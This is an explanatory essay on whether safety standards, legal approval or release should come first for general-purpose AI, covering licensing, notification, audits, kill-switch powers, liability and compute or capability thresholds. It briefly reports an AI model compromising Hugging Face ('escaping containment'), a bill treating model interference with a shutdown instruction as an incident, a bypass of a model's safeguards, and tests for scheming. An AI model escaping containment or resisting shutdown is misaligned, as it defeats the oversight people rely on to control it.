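# Safety standards, legal approval and the release of general-purpose AI: which should come first

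## Standards, legal recognition and release, and the orders they can take

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do programs that write software. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time.

Three steps affect how a general-purpose AI model reaches the public. Somebody writes a safety standard, the law recognises the standard or approves the model, and the developer releases the model. Most people would expect medicines and aircraft to follow that order. AI developers have mostly released models while others were still writing the standards and laws. Much of the argument over AI regulation is about this order, even when people argue in terms of licences, testing or delay.

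### Standards, and what they fix

The US Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which guides federal agencies in their use of standards, defines them broadly to include rules and characteristics for products, the processes and management practices behind them, definitions of terms, and methods of testing. The definition excludes codes of ethics and rules of personal conduct. For AI, a technical standard might specify how to test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and a procedural standard might specify who inside the company has to see the result before release.

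Standards usually start out voluntary and can become binding only when a law or regulation refers to them. In the United States, private bodies write many of them by consensus, which the Office of Management and Budget defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The process must be open to interested parties, allow appeals and prevent any single interest from dominating. An agency can name a standard in its own rules, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, and the standard can then bind every company under those rules.

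The reference then becomes outdated. Many of those who commented on the circular agreed that agencies should revisit such references every three to five years, but that interval may work better for boilers than for AI, whose capabilities change quickly. In January 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gave writing software, solving mathematics problems and passing the bar exam as examples of what a trained model could do. Two and a half years later, the US government was restricting access to some models because it was worried about their hacking skills.

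Standards also differ in how much they leave to the maker. A design standard prescribes materials or methods, such as a rule that a fire door be made of solid timber of a certain thickness. A performance standard states the result and leaves the means open, such as a rule that the door hold back a fire for thirty minutes. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible and appropriate, though it notes that many standards contain elements of both. The type of standard also determines what an inspector needs: a tape measure to check the door's thickness, or a furnace and an agreed test temperature to check that it holds back fire for thirty minutes.

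General-purpose AI pushes regulators towards performance standards because nobody can tell what dangers a model poses by inspecting its parts. A model begins training as a structure of random numbers and picks up its abilities from data, as Smith explains, and even leading developers have discovered new abilities and safety problems after release. A rule can specify the thickness of timber, but a model has no equivalent part to specify. A list of approved training methods would also soon be out of date. A rule written for one intended use would miss most of what a model can do, since the same model can draft a letter or look for flaws in a bank's software.

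The US government has taken this approach to AI models' hacking abilities. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models need special handling.

A performance standard is of little use without a trustworthy test, and Smith, writing in early 2024, thought the science of testing AI models was in its infancy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that governments would do better to tie their rules directly to what a model can do, but says they often learn this only after training, or even after deployment. He therefore falls back on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in. Regulators can use compute to decide which models deserve a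 closer look, but not to determine whether any of them is safe.

Design rules still make sense where the hazard is familiar, such as theft. Smith proposes that developers train frontier models in secure facilities, on secure hardware, so that nobody can steal them. An inspector can check much of this with simple physical measurements.

### Two meanings of legal recognition

A legislature or agency recognises a standard by declaring that anyone who follows it complies with the law, or that everyone must follow it. That decision applies to every product of that kind, including those not yet built. Approval covers a single system, whose developer may go ahead once a regulator has reviewed the evidence about it and granted a licence, issued a certificate or accepted a filing.

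Readers confuse standards with legal approval partly because a third activity, conformity assessment, sits between them. Conformity assessment means showing that a product meets the requirements, whether through the supplier's own declaration, testing and inspection, or certification by an outside body. Compliance and approval are separate, and a model can have either without the other. A law can recognise a standard and let each company declare that it has followed it, with no official ever examining a model. A regulator can also approve a model for which no standard exists, on whatever grounds it thinks are good.

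The strictest form of approval is approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines this as a system in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly agreed on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The paper cites the US Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as regulators that use the approach successfully. Its proposal for AI would cover only the largest projects and require approval twice, before large-scale training and again before deployment.

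Its list of the main obstacles includes the need for reliable experiments on models and for a specification of what a model must show to count as ready for deployment. These are the contents of a performance standard, so even a scheme built around approval depends on someone writing the standard first.

### Release as a range

Developers release their models in stages. The first is internal deployment, when a developer's own staff use a model before anyone outside has access. Government testers or a few chosen partners may get access next. Customers then use the model through a website or a programming interface, while the model itself stays on computers that the developer controls or rents. The most open stage is open weights, when the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, as Meta did with its Llama models, and anyone can download and modify them. A company can withdraw a hosted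 model overnight, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Where the law places its check on this range matters because some harm occurs before any customer has access. Smith gives the example of a rival state stealing a model from a poorly secured data centre during training. Another example came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Representative Lori Trahan described the episode as a model "escaping containment", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A rule that applied only at the point of sale would not have prevented either.

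### Four orders

Standards, legal recognition and release combine in four main ways.

1. Standard, approval, release. A drug company tests a new medicine against requirements that it knows in advance, and sells it once the regulator has accepted the results.
2. Release, then standard and law. In December 2026 six US technology companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, long after their models had gone on sale, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).
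3. Approval without a published standard. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and by July 8 the administration had reportedly cleared a broad launch, in a sequence set out in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.
4. All three together, in stages. Belfield would have developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually wait for permission, as models grow more capable and official bodies work out the tests.

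Real cases fit these categories loosely. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, though here it was quoting the White House at length. The December promise concerns internal standards, which a company can adopt without any of the openness or balance that the Office of Management and Budget expects of a consensus standard, and no statute yet backs them. The same companies also promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, a month before the standards are due, so the auditor may start with little to audit against.

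Even within a single bill, a legal duty could also take effect before the guidance on how to meet it exists. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to require that developers be able to shut their models down, and 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to do it.

### Licence, notification, audit and the power to halt

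In public debate, people use "approval" for at least four different tools. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens under each if the government does nothing.

Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for approval before proceeding. Smith illustrates the many forms this could take with Microsoft, which supplied the computing hardware for ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which developed it. Microsoft might need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI might need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead require a single licence before development begins, with conditions that apply through training and deployment. Or it could license only deployment and refuse any model whose developer had trained it carelessly, which would regulate training without requiring a second licence.

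Under a duty to notify, the developer must tell the government something but does not need its permission to proceed. Belfield's scheme begins with notice of planned training runs. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in late June 2026, would instead require developers to report safety incidents involving their models, according to Nextgov/FCW. Notification is valuable because it gives officials information they would otherwise lack. For a long time, they learnt of new models from public announcements.

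In an audit, an outsider checks whether a developer has done what the law, or its own published policy, requires. Release may or may not depend on the result. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares three state laws on frontier models and finds that only the Illinois law requires third-party audits. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit developers. Virginia has only told officials to study whether such bodies would work.

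Unlike a licence, a power to halt leaves a model available unless the government acts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, developers would not need anyone's consent before release, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend or shut down a model after a serious incident. Qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour by the model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and interference by the model with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that offer models through an interface or hosted service, and it is hard to see how any such order could stop people from running copies of open weights on their own machines.

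Some proposals combine the tools. The American AI Security Act would require government review before release, but developers could deploy if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Because a missed deadline in effect counts as approval, the bill is much weaker than a licence, though much stronger than a duty to notify.

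A power to halt can also work like a licence in practice. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a limited preview of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and calls the result a de facto licensing system. The timing is consistent with that account, but OpenAI's motive is an inference, because the company mentioned only a government request.

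No licence existed in law. The executive order expressly declines to authorise one, and Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not have created one without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress. A developer that waits for federal approval may be responding to pressure that no court has tested.

### From licensing proposals to pre-release review

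Licensing became a serious part of the US debate in 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would have required developers of advanced models to register with a government body and follow its rules during training and deployment. Europe passed its AI Act in 2024 before working out the details, and Belfield noted that September that it was still consulting on the code of practice for frontier systems. A US bill of December 2024 would have created an office to review models for national security risks and barred the deployment of risky ones; it is now defunct, according to *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would put the Department of Energy in charge of reviewing models before sale. Daniel Ho of Stanford,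 quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, thought such testing was important but insufficient without reports of harm afterwards. Mythos, whose hacking abilities Anthropic announced in April 2026, prompted the executive branch to act. The June order set out a voluntary framework for government access before release, which the administration finalised in August but, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, had still not published by mid-October. On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the voluntary review mandatory.

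## The arguments for approving first and for releasing first

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires of medicines. The White House chief of staff soon played this down, and the order that followed in June was voluntary. Both sides had been using the comparison with drugs for years. Supporters of approval credit the FDA with turning a trade in quack remedies into one that people around the world trust, while opponents point to patients who died waiting for medicines already on sale in Europe.

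### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters of approving first argue that a court could not undo some of the harms they fear, such as an epidemic, by awarding damages. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why the most capable models need rules of their own: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting or noticing them, the developer struggles to prevent misuse once the model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond the reach of the original safeguards. The dangerous abilities it considers include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

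*Certified Safe* makes the same point with a story from 1937. A drug company, S.E. Massengill, checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid medicine for strep throat, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists and retrieved every remaining gallon, but more than 100 people had died by then. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Even a recall this thorough would be impossible for a model with open weights.

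Opponents doubt that requiring approval first would keep dangerous capabilities from attackers. Daniel Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, expects other countries to keep producing frontier models, some with open weights. American firms would then pay for compliance while determined attackers found the same capabilities elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how far behind the alternatives are. Holding back a dangerous model for a year gives hospitals and banks time to repair their software, but a month's delay probably achieves little.

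### Evidence and a common bar

A second argument for approval is that companies will pay for research into their models if they cannot sell them without evidence. This would hold even if most models turned out to be harmless. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Fines give companies much less reason to do the research, because large technology firms can budget for them.

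One argument for approving first is that a regulator has the most power just before a product enters the market. Drug regulation offers some support for this. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Their makers had promised to carry out 85 further studies after approval, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

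The AI Now Institute is much less sure that the lesson carries over to general-purpose models. It thinks FDA-style review would work best for particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product does its job. Identifying the underlying model's possible harms in advance may be intractable, and developers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific claims that anyone could test. Many of the people the institute consulted concluded that AI did not need an FDA, at least not in that exact form, but thought companies should have to document their models, including the training data, so that others could test the products built on them.

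Supporters also argue that requiring every developer to pass the same tests reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Without such a rule, a developer that spends three months on safety tests may lose the market to a rival that spends three weeks. *Certified Safe* cites news reports that OpenAI pushed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, adds that the present arrangement neither binds developers nor treats them equally. Developers can withdraw from voluntary review at any time. He says the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable model followed another company's discovery of a way around the model's safeguards, and that no systematic evaluation had found Fable riskier than other models. In his judgement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but it faced no such order. He would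 make review mandatory, publish as much of it as possible, and put a time limit on any decision to block a model.

Castro looks at the same administration and draws the opposite conclusion. He asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. He argues that technical decisions become political once a firm needs permission to release a model. Sexton concedes that a future administration could abuse a formal power to block models, and suggests that licensed private auditors might offer some protection, though the developers would be paying them. Both men think officials have acted, or would act, arbitrarily, but they disagree about whether a statute would restrain those officials or give them more power.

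### The *Certified Safe* procedure

*Certified Safe* turns the case for approval into a procedure, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

1. A developer planning a training run above a very large compute threshold applies for a Training Authorization. This sets out the details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how its abilities will grow, and confirms that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
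2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a Certification Basis. It lists what the model must show before the developer may deploy it, and the developer plans experiments to meet each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. A model that meets every requirement gets a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the company may offer it, and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

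The procedure starts before training because a trained model could be stolen. The model is in effect a single computer file, and a thief who copies it avoids the cost of training, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars. Belfield also sees a possible role for approval before training, and compares it to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

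The proposal lists several of its own weaknesses, including that a company might use a model internally without approval and that the compute threshold might fail to filter out safe models. The aviation record it cites as an example is impressive, with two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024 by its count. But aircraft regulators know what a wing has to withstand, whereas the two sides would have to write a new Certification Basis for each AI model.

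### Learning from use, and the cost of waiting

People who would release first argue that nobody can foresee how a general-purpose tool will behave, or what people will do with it, until it is in use. They do not usually claim that models are harmless. Carpenter and Ezell offer some support for their argument. Developers test models by red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, but this tends to cover dangers that somebody has already imagined. Similarly, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.

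Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this. They want developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to reassess its risks when they learn something important. They would still require a risk assessment before release, because learning from mistakes works well only when the mistakes are small.

Another argument for releasing first is that people lose benefits while they wait for approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay written in response to Hassett, begins with beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for hypertension and angina. The essay estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when an approved drug does harm, but rarely when someone dies because a drug was delayed.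 The essay also notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

That last comparison overstates the point, because the years include laboratory work and clinical trials as well as the regulator's review. *Certified Safe* puts the review alone at 6 to 10 months. The objection still holds, because even a review of that length would take up much of a model's commercial life.

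Opponents of approval emphasise cyber defence more than any other benefit, because a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them. Castro argues that critical systems already run on insecure code, which criminals exploit without advanced AI, and that governments should concentrate on repairing it. The two sides nearly agree on early access for defenders. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access before anyone else, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls early access reasonable. They still differ on whether the government should be able to forbid wider release.

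### Who can afford the gate

Large companies can hire lawyers and survive a delayed launch, but start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often cannot. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* predicts that requiring approval would entrench the leading companies. The AI Now Institute, which wants tougher rules, also calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition, and notes that Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* had posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper says that their employers did not necessarily endorse it.

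*Certified Safe* answers that approval would cover only the largest projects. Training one of the most capable models cost around $100 million in 2024, so a university laboratory with a small model would not need approval. This is a good answer for small developers but a weaker one for a growing company whose projects will soon be large enough to need it.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that drug approval works partly because the industry has few enough firms for a regulator to watch. If they are right, the market concentration that critics fear would make the regulator's job easier, and the regulator might have little reason to oppose it.

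### When lawsuits are enough

Those who favour release first can also argue that courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them reason to be careful even without a regulator. Supporters of approval first reply that these payments would not cover all the harm. *Certified Safe* argues that in the worst cases the harm would spread across whole populations, while developers and users would keep most of the rewards.

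In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell worked out when each side of this exchange is right. In his model, a firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society is best off when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as low as possible.

A firm that faces only the threat of lawsuits minimises a different sum, x + p(x)q × min(h, y), where q is the probability that victims sue it successfully and y is the firm's assets, the most it can lose. If the firm can pay in full and victims always sue successfully, the two sums are the same, and the firm chooses the right amount of care without an official telling it to. If either condition fails, it spends too little on care.

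Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million, even if every victim sues and wins, because it can't lose more than it is worth. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $50 million on a safeguard that would remove the danger entirely.

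In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard based on the average, which is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Shavell concluded that it is generally best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose if there were no lawsuits, and liability pushes the more dangerous firms to go beyond it.

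Applied to AI, this favours lawsuits for ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that costs a customer money, where victims know who hurt them and the company can pay. It favours rules set in advance for catastrophes and for harms that victims cannot trace. The AI Now Institute considers proof of causation a significant barrier in AI cases. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal to design AI agents that obey the law, which divides cases in a similar way. The proposal would require certification before deployment in high-risk settings, especially government, and lighter measures such as disclosure elsewhere, with liability alongside.

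Shavell's model also partly supports the opponents of approval, since developers usually know far more about their AI systems than officials do. An approval scheme can narrow that gap by making developers share their test results, but only if the tests measure the danger.

### Where AI differs from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, examine the comparison between AI and drugs more closely than most people who use it. They define approval regulation as a regulator's power both to require tests and to use the results to veto what the firm does next. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to undergo conformity assessment before deployment, and a 2023 US executive order required some developers to report test results, but neither combined the two powers.

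Each power strengthens the other. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. Drug companies make much of their profit from new products, so even a successful company has reason to behave well towards an agency whose approval it will soon need again. Most of the cost comes from the experiments, and little from the agency's decision.

This depends on conditions that took most of a century to develop. The regulator can identify the product and its maker, knows roughly which dangers to look for, and can see that tests are taking place. Doctors, hospitals and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely. Carpenter and Ezell find that AI fits these conditions badly in several ways.

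A general-purpose AI model is hard to define as a product. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Developers and their customers can change a model by training it further or by adding software that lets it take actions. Either change may make it more dangerous, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. A regulator would have to decide which changes require new approval, and whether to examine the developer, the company that builds the model into a product, or both. The company building the product may know much less about the model than the developer does.

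The uncertainty about AI also differs in kind from the uncertainty about drugs. Drug regulators have spent decades measuring liver damage and can estimate how likely a drug is to cause it. With AI, experts may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. There are also dangers nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and Ezell do not think this justifies the strictest possible rule, because anyone who imagines the worst outcome should also consider how people would respond to it.

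Risks from AI may spread across borders, and laboratories may move to countries with looser rules, so agreement between governments matters more for AI than for drugs. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging. European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American approach rather than pulling American standards down. Many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter than America's.

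Finally, a model can do harm before anyone sells it. An abandoned drug threatens hardly anyone, but a thief could steal an unreleased model and use it. This raises the question of whether approval should cover large training runs and the data centres that host them. *Certified Safe* would cover the training runs, but that requires a regulator able to monitor work inside the laboratories. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody monitors AI developers on anything like that scale. Frontier training needs a lot of computing power, which might at least help officials detect unreported runs.

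Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but they do not rule them out for the future. They recommend learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting, while researchers improve the tests. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. The 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market but not block new ones, and until 1962 companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked.

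They also acknowledge the main weakness of their advice, which is that a catastrophe could happen while everyone is still learning. The US administration's voluntary review has since raised a more practical difficulty. It looks like the sort of light rule they had in mind, but outsiders could learn little from it while it remained unpublished.

### Whether a licence would be censorship

In the United States, opponents also argue that requiring approval would violate the First Amendment. Castro considers AI models closer to publishing than to pharmaceuticals. American law punishes fraud and defamation after publication but does not require writers to get permission first. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* suggests that a drug-style approval process would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before it happens.

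Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, want to restrict dangerous models and think a well-designed approval law would survive a constitutional challenge. To work out what the Constitution protects, they look at a 1990s case in which a developer named Bernstein challenged the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A federal district court agreed that his software was a form of speech, but on their reading, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. They compare a model's parameters to object code, since nobody communicates by discussing trillions of numbers. But they expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and the text that people produce with a model.

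So they assume that a licence would affect speech, and ask what would make it lawful. Courts have allowed licensing schemes that apply clear standards, decide promptly, let applicants go to court and require the government to justify a refusal. A regulator would therefore need clear standards before it could turn anyone down.

Much would then depend on what the tests measure. Mark and Scher think a court might treat a test for scheming or power-seeking as a rule about conduct, which the government could defend by showing a substantial link to an important interest. A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content, so the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. They see some support for the government in a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let it stop a charity from training designated terrorist groups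 in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. They are less confident that courts would accept the risk of humans losing control of AI as a justification, because some judges may find it too speculative.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, or on the status of what a model writes. The objection therefore poses a serious legal risk, especially for schemes with vague criteria or no deadline. Mark and Scher see administrative law as a bigger obstacle, because agencies may be unable to write rules as fast as the technology changes.

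### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on which mistakes people think they can reverse. Someone worried about a chatbot giving bad advice will want to release it and fix it, while someone worried about a stolen model helping to make a pathogen will want to check first. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment, so irreversibility does not automatically favour caution. The likelihood and potential size of each loss also matter.

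The sides also disagree about how reliable tests are. If tests reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones, requiring approval before release blocks the dangerous models and only briefly delays the safe ones. With unreliable tests, the same requirement delays good models and lets some bad ones through with an official endorsement. Even Sexton calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact". This is the most promising disagreement to work on, because both sides want better tests. Castro would have Congress give more money to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, and Sexton would raise its budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million.

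More research will not settle who should bear the harm from a mistake. A developer that releases too early keeps the revenue, while others may bear much of the damage. An official who approves too slowly escapes blame, while patients and software users go without products that could help them. The AI Now Institute points out that the people who buy an AI system are often not the people it affects, as when a bank or an employer uses one to judge applicants. A customer can decide whether a new model is worth the risk, but an applicant may never learn that the bank or employer used one.

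## What brings a system under the rules

No regulator could review every model, so a law has to say which ones it covers. Most laws use a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. The alternatives are a model's measured ability to do something dangerous and the size of its developer.

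The choice of threshold also affects how early a review can begin. Suppose a developer plans to start training a model in March, finish in June and release it in September. By February it knows roughly how much compute the run will take, so under a compute threshold it can notify the regulator before training starts. A capability threshold can't apply until somebody has tested the model, and tests won't give reliable results before June. A threshold based on company spending would already apply in January, whatever the company planned to train.

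### Counting operations

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a common approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, therefore takes

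6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half the 10^26 used in American texts. These include President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), describes a second method, which is based on the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. With 16,000 chips that each have a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of it, the same model would take about 69 days to train. Erben and colleagues want developers to report the results of both methods, because a large gap between them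 may point to a false report.

A developer has to settle most of these numbers before it starts training. Erben and colleagues estimate that it will usually know one to three weeks before the main training run that the model will pass the threshold. They recommend that the developer first notify the regulator even earlier, when it finalises its compute allocation, and send fuller reports when training ends and when the model is finished.

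Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The drafters' reason, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance.

A notice this early mainly gives the regulator time to prepare. It provides little evidence of danger, because the model does not exist yet. If a regulator needs four weeks to assemble experts and equipment, it needs to hear about the model at least four weeks before the developer finishes it. Belfield would go further and let the threshold trigger an audit or a risk assessment before training begins. Under the EU's procedure, the developer of a model above the threshold has duties, such as assessing the model's risks, reporting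 serious incidents and protecting the model from theft, but does not have to wait for permission to carry on.

### Where the count goes wrong

Compute tracks ability in a general way. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which models with larger training runs tended to predict the next word better. But they warn that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task, and regulators often worry about single tasks, such as finding flaws in a bank's software.

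The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. Developers keep finding better algorithms, so the best model somebody can train just below a fixed compute threshold improves every year. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect because the small model gains some of the large one's abilities with much less compute.

Some models also improve their answers by using more compute after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering and generally does better the longer it runs. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such models make training compute a worse guide to danger. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly took less than 10^26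 FLOP to train. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether hundreds of small models working together would be any safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The second model would fall below both the American and the European thresholds. The real saving will vary from task to task.

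A new model can take less compute to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI does not publish the figures. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves a model's reasoning and behaviour, and had not yet scaled that stage up to the size of its largest earlier runs. Epoch expected compute to rise again in later models, but even a temporary drop could put a leading company's newest model below a regulator's compute threshold that an older one had exceeded.

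People also disagree about which computation to count. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, should the repeated work count twice? Should the total include the compute that another model used to write the training data? Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but expect the answers to vary between American states, so that a model might come under the law in one state but not in another. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to updating the released model's parameters, unless the rules specifically exclude it. That is a sensible default, but someone would have to revise the exclusions as training methods changed.

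Someone also has to check the compute total that a developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such investigations would catch some developers that underreport, but they would also cast suspicion on any honest developer that had found a better algorithm. Cloud companies' records might show whether a developer had underreported, though it is unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand them.

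These faults weaken compute more as a measure of danger than as an early warning. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter and add controls on how people use models after release. Ansari judges that fifteen of twenty possible controls already have a technical basis in commercial services. The controls work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs a model itself.

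### Testing for the dangerous ability

A capability threshold avoids the problem of proxies because it is based on the ability that worries the government. Executive Order 14409 uses one for hacking, measured by classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the amount of compute behind the model makes no difference.

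Testing then has to happen after the model is finished and before it is released. If testing takes three weeks, the developer either waits three weeks or tests earlier versions and hopes that the results still hold. To save time, the order lets developers ask the government about models still under development, but this helps only if the ability has already appeared. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that it may be impossible to tell what a half-trained model can do. A capability threshold therefore does little to protect a model from theft during training, because nobody may yet know that it is worth guarding.

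The result also depends on who does the testing and how hard they try. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model cannot break in, while one who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Better software tools, more skilled staff or more time for the model to reason can also change the result. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the effort behind the test as well as the score, or two competent laboratories could disagree about whether the same model meets it.

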